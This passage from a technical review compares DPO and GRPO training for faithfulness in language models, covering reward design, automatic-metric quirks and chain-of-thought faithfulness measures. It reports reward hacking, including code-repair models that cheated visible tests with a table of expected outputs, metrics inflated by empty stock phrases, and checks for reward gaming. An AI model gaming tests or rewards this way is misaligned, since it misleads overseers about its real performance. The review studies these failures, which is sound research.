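Chen and colleagues did not run DPO with the all-or-nothing reward because, for many questions, all eight answers get the same reward, which leaves no pair to train on. GRPO also learns nothing from such a group, but it can return to the question later, when the model's answers may have changed.

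### Repeated rounds of DPO

In iterated DPO, each newly trained model writes the answers for the next round of pairs. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared iterated DPO with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 retrieved web pages. The model could answer from the pages or from memory, and a judge checked its answer against a reference, so the comparison measures factuality more than faithfulness.

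Their GRPO reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model would be right with probability *p*, answering has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so declining is better when *p* is below one half.

The DPO pairs set a very different threshold. For each training question, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers and treated the question as unknown only if all 256 were wrong. The preferred response was "I don't know" for unknown questions and a correct answer for all others, and the rejected response was always a wrong answer. If the model was right even once in 256 tries, no pair for that question taught it to decline.

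They also ran GRPO with two other rewards. One treats declining as no better than a wrong answer. The other does the same except on unknown questions, where declining is the only response that earns a reward, and this comes close to the target of the DPO pairs. Since their truthfulness score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, one can work out all three outcomes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

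| Training | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 48.8 | 7.7 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 50.5 | 5.8 |
| Iterated DPO, third round | 29.5 | 57.5 | 13.0 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 33.9 | 52.9 | 13.2 |
| GRPO, declining never rewarded | 39.5 | 60.3 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, declining rewarded on unknown questions | 30.6 | 58.0 | 11.4 |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 19.4 | 56.6 | 24.0 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning beats offline and iterated DPO. It clearly made fewer errors with the three-valued reward, but when GRPO had nearly the same target as the DPO pairs, its results were almost identical to those of the third round of iterated DPO. Most of GRPO's remaining advantage seems to come from a reward that makes declining the better choice more often. DPO could pursue the same goal with pairs that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer when the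 model is usually wrong, and a correct answer above "I don't know" when it is usually right.

A single round of DPO did almost nothing here, so training on new answers was essential. But the fourth round undid much of the third round's gain on all four question sets tested. A developer would need a separate validation set to know when to stop, and picking the third round after seeing the test results somewhat overstates how well iterated DPO would work in practice.

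### Fresh answers without GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) most cleanly separates the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the loss, though it doesn't study grounding. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same reward under both losses. The reward came from a program that checks the final answer for mathematics, and from a reward model for general instructions. They also varied how often the model that writes the answers received the latest parameters. It never received them in offline DPO, received them at every training step in online DPO, and received them every 5 to 100 steps in semi-online DPO.

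On Math500, a set of competition problems, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, while every version with updates, including GRPO, reached between 57.2% and 58.9%. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 53.2% for offline DPO, 75.2% for GRPO, 81.6% for semi-online DPO with updates every ten steps, and 83.1% for online DPO. Training on fresh answers improved results substantially on both tasks, and replacing the DPO loss with GRPO's brought little or no further gain.

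If this carries over to grounding, the 5.7-point lead over DPO that GRPO achieved when trained for precision alone may come more from training on fresh answers than from GRPO itself. A semi-online DPO run with a combined reward for support and relevance seems the obvious thing to try, though it would still have some of the problems in this section. In the instruction-following runs, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. In mathematics, some DPO runs collapsed into very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed.

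### Rewards aimed at the context

Reinforcement learning was used for grounding before GRPO became popular. In *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*, Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to prefer responses that the supplied text supports. They built its training data from synthetic pairs and existing datasets on whether one text follows from another, without annotations from people or large commercial models. They then used PPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct with this reward model, and GPT-4 judged the resulting answers to be much better grounded. This method keeps the separate reward model that DPO removed, but that model can score any new answer the policy writes.

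Rewarding correct answers to ordinary questions apparently does little to make a model follow a document that contradicts its memory. Gupta and Gupta tested five variants of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, four of them trained on ordinary questions with true passages. Training for correct answers raised the model's F1 score on HotpotQA from 44 to 56, but had much less effect when the document and the model's memory conflicted. The best of the five variants, which used a prompt that stressed the evidence, raised the share of document answers in conflicts by 3.6 points in a single run and by 1.7 averaged over four runs, compared with 9.2 for DPO on conflict pairs. The fifth variant rewarded the document's answer in conflicts and gained only 0.8 points. GRPO still added almost nothing after SFT had made the document's answer more common, so the small gain doesn't seem to be explained just by the model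 rarely writing that answer and leaving GRPO with nothing to reward.

A reward that targets the context can also produce bad answers. Si and colleagues first used plain GRPO with a reward for matching the correct short answer. Accuracy on short questions rose, but the model started copying fragments of the document even when asked for a summary or a full explanation. The quality of its long answers, as scored by GPT-4o, fell from 64.3 to 23.5.

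Their remedy was to have the model write a long answer and a short one, and to reward each separately. To score the long answer, they substitute it for the document and check whether the model can still work out the correct short answer. The quality score then rose to 79.7. The check can miss unsupported details, since "It opened in 1987 in a former railway depot" leads to the right year just as well as the faithful sentence does. Even so, the share of news summaries with no unsupported statements rose from 64.2% to 74.4%, compared with 65.2% for Context-DPO. The two methods used different training data, and Context-DPO's pairs contain no summaries, so the difference is stronger evidence about the breadth of the training than about GRPO.

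*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to diagnose heart conditions from intensive-care records, also confounds algorithm with target. Its GRPO reward combines support from the records, at double weight, with correctness and a valid format. The DPO baseline uses pairs ranked by support alone. Any difference in diagnostic accuracy between the two therefore partly reflects the choice of pairs.

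GRPO can raise accuracy and grounding together. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the accuracy score for the top three diagnoses from 37.0 to 54.5 and the grounding score from 47.6 to 78.2. SFT on worked examples raised accuracy to 49.1 but lowered grounding to 36.5, so a model can learn to name the right disease while explaining it less faithfully.

*HARPO* (2026) rewards good writing only when a checker judges the answer free of hallucination. If the rewards were simply added together, a model could compensate for an invented fact with better prose. The condition prevents this, but only for inventions the checker catches.

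### Computing costs and current use

DPO needs less hardware at any one time than GRPO. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, DPO ran on 16 H100 GPUs, while GRPO used 32 for training, 8 for writing answers and another 32 for VeriScore. These counts don't give the total compute without running times, and DPO also needed VeriScore to choose its pairs. DPO required about 40,000 scored answers, ten for each question, while GRPO required only about 16,000.

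Speed is the harder requirement for GRPO, because training has to wait for the scores. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so scoring 16,000 answers one at a time would have taken 22 days. The researchers ran the checks in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or less than a day in total. Chen and colleagues instead checked each whole answer in one pass against web pages collected beforehand, which let them process two to four times as many answers as with VeriScore in the same time.

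Semi-online DPO falls between the two. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that it trains on only two answers per question, which saves memory, and that the model can write all the answers for the next several steps in parallel.

Developers of released models often use both DPO and online reinforcement learning. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a light round of SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI put DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. Both developers presented DPO as a way to improve general performance, not faithfulness. A developer who wants faithfulness could follow the Olmo 3 order, starting with DPO on grounding pairs, which takes little compute, and then running a shorter online stage that rewards both support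 and relevance.

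## Does training on one measure of faithfulness improve the others?

When an automatic measure labels the faithfulness pairs, the model may learn the quirks of that measure along with faithfulness, or instead of it. For example, training one model on VeriScore precision made its answers more superficial.

These quirks can be large. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended the fragment "the document discusses" to summaries, which adds no information. Scores from four measures (SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) rose by 0.1 to 0.15. Except for SummaC, which didn't respond to real corrections, that is about as much as the scores typically rise when a person corrects a real error. Copying a random sentence from the source into a faulty summary also raised most scores, although the error was still there. A developer who ranked the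 museum model's answers with such a measure could teach the model to use stock phrases.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge, was much harder to fool in this way, but it relied partly on its own knowledge. When documents contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary documents. That is still rare, but these are the cases where training should make a model follow the document.

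### Two imperfect measures for summaries

One remedy is to require two different measures to agree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, combined SBERTScore, which finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, with SummaC, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The model being trained wrote two similar summaries of each document, and both measures scored them. Ye and colleagues discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs where the measures favoured different summaries, then trained the model on the rest with DPO.

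If each measure is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 30% of pairs. After filtering out those pairs, about 95% of the remaining labels would be right. The real accuracy is probably lower, because the filter can't remove errors that both measures make.

Ye and colleagues tested the models on news articles (XSUM) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). AlignScore and FactCC played no part in the training. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's summary to the starting model's, in percent:

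| Dataset | Model | AlignScore | FactCC | Judge prefers trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | BART-large | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 51.4 |
| | GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 44.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 42.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 39.0 |
| TL;DR | BART-large | 84.9 → 94.2 | 43.2 → 65.6 | 47.2 |
| | GPT-J | 89.6 → 93.8 | 30.9 → 46.0 | 46.8 |
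| | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4 → 93.5 | 73.7 → 84.1 | 43.4 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.1 → 90.9 | 66.7 → 75.8 | 40.8 |

Both measures improved in every row, though the two newer models gained less than three points on AlignScore. How the pairs were labeled also mattered. An earlier method assumes that the most probable summary is the more faithful one. For BART on XSUM, with the same kinds of pairs, labels based on this assumption gave AlignScores of 62.0 and 36.3, while the filtered labels gave 86.6 and 86.1.

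Training on two measures was also less likely to lower AlignScore than training on one. Ye and colleagues trained every model on two kinds of pairs, which gives 16 comparisons across the two datasets. AlignScore fell below the starting model's in 13 of the 32 runs with labels from a single measure, but in none of the runs with both, even without the filter. The average AlignScore was 80.7 before training, about 84 with one measure, 86.3 with both, and 87.8 with both plus the filter. The filter helped in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Without it, a disputed pair contributes two opposite labels, which mostly hold the model back.

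AlignScore and FactCC are weak independent tests, however, because both rely on the same kind of text comparison as SummaC. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the same empty phrase raises both SummaC and AlignScore scores. GPT-4o-mini is a more independent check. When Ye and colleagues used it to look for errors, it judged more summaries error-free after training. But when they used it to judge overall quality, it preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of the eight rows, mostly because they contained more detail. The trained models apparently became more accurate partly by including less detail. Ye and colleagues collected no human judgements, so nobody has confirmed either finding by comparing the summaries with their sources.

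### When "faithful" describes the reasoning

Stated reasoning is faithful when it reflects what produced the model's answer. Suppose the museum model writes, "The page gives 1987, so the museum opened in 1987." The page supports this, but if someone changes the first year in that sentence to 1991 and the model still answers 1987, the written reasoning probably didn't determine the answer. Conversely, a model that writes "I trust my memory of 1985 more than the page" may be describing its reasoning accurately even though the page contradicts its answer.

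Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used six measures of this property:

- Early Answering cuts off part of the reasoning, Adding Mistake puts an error into it, and Filler Token replaces it with dots. The more the original answer loses probability, the higher the score.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and the answer should stay the same.
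- CC-SHAP compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the reasoning.
- The parametric measure makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and counts how often the answer changes.

Sun and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. For each question, the model wrote 40 pieces of reasoning, which were scored on a single measure. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair, while SFT used only the highest-scoring one. CC-SHAP was too slow to use for training. The table shows how many of 12 runs, half with DPO and half with SFT, improved on each measure. The last row has only 11 runs because they left out one SFT run that did exceptionally badly.

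| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding Mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Filler Token | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Parametric (of 11) | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 |

Chance alone would improve about half the runs, so some of the transfers between measures are weak. Early Answering and Filler Token improved fairly reliably whichever measure was used for training, while Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing did not. After training on Adding Mistake, Paraphrasing got worse in all six OpenBookQA runs but improved in four of the six LogiQA runs. These two measures plausibly conflict, because a model that reacts more strongly to any change in its reasoning would do better on Adding Mistake and worse on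 Paraphrasing.

The gains that transferred were often small. When the three models trained with DPO on Adding Mistake for LogiQA, their scores on that measure rose by 0.17 on average. Early Answering rose by 0.03 and Filler Token by 0.04, while Paraphrasing fell by 0.01. Across all measures, the average gain was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with SFT. Sun and colleagues recommend training on the parametric measure because its gains transferred most consistently, but it takes about 20 minutes per instance on an A100 GPU, compared with 0.04 seconds for Early Answering.

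They also merged pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models trained on different measures by combining their parameter changes. Merging the Early Answering and Adding Mistake models raised the Early Answering score to 0.31, from 0.12 for the base model and 0.15 for the better of the two. But every merged model did worse than the base model on Paraphrasing, so merging didn't resolve the conflict.

### What manual reading showed

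Sun and colleagues read reasoning from four DPO versions of Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the 20 cases with the largest gains on each of four measures. These cases came from only 27 questions. For 15 of those questions, the reasoning improved greatly on at least two measures, usually because it fitted the chosen answer better.

Reasoning that fits an answer better can still support a wrong one, and 4 of the 15 answers were wrong. When asked which wheel would stop a car quicker, the model wrongly chose the one with wet brake pads. Before DPO, its reasoning sensibly favoured dry pads, which contradicted its choice. Afterwards, it supported the choice with the false claim that water increases friction by acting as a "bonding agent", and its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

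Other changes helped on only one measure. Two questions stood out only on Early Answering. In both, the original reasoning revealed the answer near the start, while the trained model went through the options first. Moving the decisive statement later raises this score even if the model still chooses its answer in the same way. Eight questions stood out only on Adding Mistake. In these, the trained model had mainly removed repetition, shortening the reasoning from 899 to 730 characters on average. An inserted error may have more effect when less of the surrounding text contradicts it. But length changed little across the whole test, so shortening can't explain the overall gains.

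A model's stated reasoning can also become more faithful while its bad behaviour continues. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models learned to repair code through reinforcement learning that rewarded passing visible tests. They could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Training for more faithful reasoning didn't stop the cheating, but the models' reasoning included an acknowledgement of it much more often, which would help a person monitoring them.

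### Editing the steps between question and answer

When a model reasons in free-form text, it is hard to say what its answer should be after the reasoning is edited. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one task, the model fills in a checklist about a student's chemistry answer and then gives a grade. If the checklist implies a grade of 7 and someone changes a one-point item from true to false, the grade should become 6.

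Write *u* for the model's own structure, *y* for its answer and *C* for the rule. After the edit, these become *u*\* and *y*\*. Somov and colleagues define two scores:

$$F_{\mathrm{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = C(u_i)\right], \qquad F_{\mathrm{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = C(u_i)\ \text{and}\ y_i^* = C(u_i^*)\right]$$

The first score measures whether the answer fits the model's own structure, and the second also requires the answer to change correctly when that structure is edited. Across 12 models, the second score was on average 18 to 23 points lower on three of the four tasks. Many answers that agreed with a checklist evidently didn't depend on it.

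Somov and colleagues then used DPO to train two models to follow the edits. As in Context-DPO, the dispreferred response is a "stubborn" one that keeps the original answer. The results for Qwen-3 8B are in percent, and the last column divides *F*<sub>Strong</sub> by *F*<sub>ID</sub>:

| Task | Accuracy | *F*<sub>ID</sub> | *F*<sub>Strong</sub> | Consistent answers that also follow the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
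| Grading chemistry answers | 30 → 30 | 63 → 86 | 52 → 73 | 83 → 85 |
| Checking claims | 63 → 92 | 72 → 93 | 31 → 29 | 43 → 31 |
| Checking statements against tables | 46 → 79 | 28 → 33 | 19 → 26 | 68 → 79 |
| Predicting program output | 46 → 59 | 55 → 60 | 30 → 37 | 55 → 62 |

In claim checking, the model became far more accurate and more consistent with its own checklist, but it did not get better at following edits. An evaluation without edits would have shown a large gain in faithfulness. In chemistry grading, *F*<sub>Strong</sub> rose by 21 points, but almost all of the gain came from better agreement before the edit. On Llama-3.1 8B, *F*<sub>Strong</sub> rose by only one to three points on three tasks, and it rose by 12 points on program output, where the standard deviation across three training runs was 14.

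Stronger instructions to follow the edited structure raised Qwen's *F*<sub>Strong</sub> on chemistry from 52% to 63% but lowered it on claim checking from 31% to 21%. Having the model pass the structure to a program that applies the rule worked much better, and the gap between the two scores fell below three points in most cases. The model then only has to copy the structure correctly, so a tool may be more useful than DPO for tasks with a fixed rule.

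Following an edited checklist is different from following a document. If a student explained a point correctly but someone marks it false on the checklist, a lower grade is faithful to the checklist but not to the student's answer. Training for one kind of faithfulness could therefore harm the other.

### GRPO and DPO on mathematics

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics problems and tested them on 200 others. DPO used about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs, while GRPO rewarded correct answers and a fixed format. Neither trained on a measure of faithfulness. To assess the reasoning, they used an entailment score, which estimates whether it implies a reference explanation, and a rating by Gemma 3 27B:

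| Model | Training | Correct answers (%) | Entailment score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | DPO | 31.5 | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| | GRPO | 25.0 | 0.476 | 0.120 |
| 14B | DPO | 74.0 | 0.314 | 0.576 |
| | GRPO | 75.5 | 0.491 | 0.748 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO produces more faithful reasoning in large models. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO got three quarters of the problems wrong and still had almost as high an entailment score as the largest model. The judge's rating was six times higher for the largest model, so the two measures track very different things. Results were also unstable. Accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 16.5% with DPO and 5.5% with GRPO, probably because the same training settings didn't suit every model size.

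Neither measure tests whether the reasoning produced the answer. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. A judge's rating is closer to plausibility. The results suggest that GRPO led to better-looking solutions in the largest model, but they are little evidence of whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

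### What would make a test convincing

A convincing test needs a measure that was not used in training and works differently from the one that was, people to check a sample of the results, and material unlike the training data. All three are feasible for answers based on documents. The study of hospital summaries by Liu, Ni and colleagues included all three, and only the test on records from other patients showed how little of the gain carried over.

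It is harder for people to judge whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, because they can't see what produced the answer. Sun and colleagues left out a human study for this reason. People can still check narrower points, such as whether an explanation mentions a hint that changed the answer.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues inserted a word or a hint, such as a teacher's supposed opinion, into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They used GRPO to reward explanations that mentioned the insertion when it had changed the answer and omitted it when it hadn't. Their score is the correlation between the insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero. They also checked for two ways of gaming the reward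 and found that explanations got shorter but didn't copy more of the question.

The correlation rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66 on new questions from the training datasets, and to as high as 0.69 on datasets the models hadn't trained on. But the gain almost vanished when the models were tested on a different kind of insertion from the one they had trained on. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on random words and tested on hints, the correlation reached only 0.18. Qwen3-8B showed no similar effect, and neither did training on hints and testing on random words.

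Cheah and colleagues argue that fixed preference pairs are poorly suited to this goal because what influences a model's answers changes as it trains. Their own method has a similar weakness. They identified the influential insertions only once, before training, so some of the gain may come from answers shifting to match the old labels. Testing each insertion again on the trained model, and having people check for mentions that the word-matching program misses, would show how much of the gain is real.
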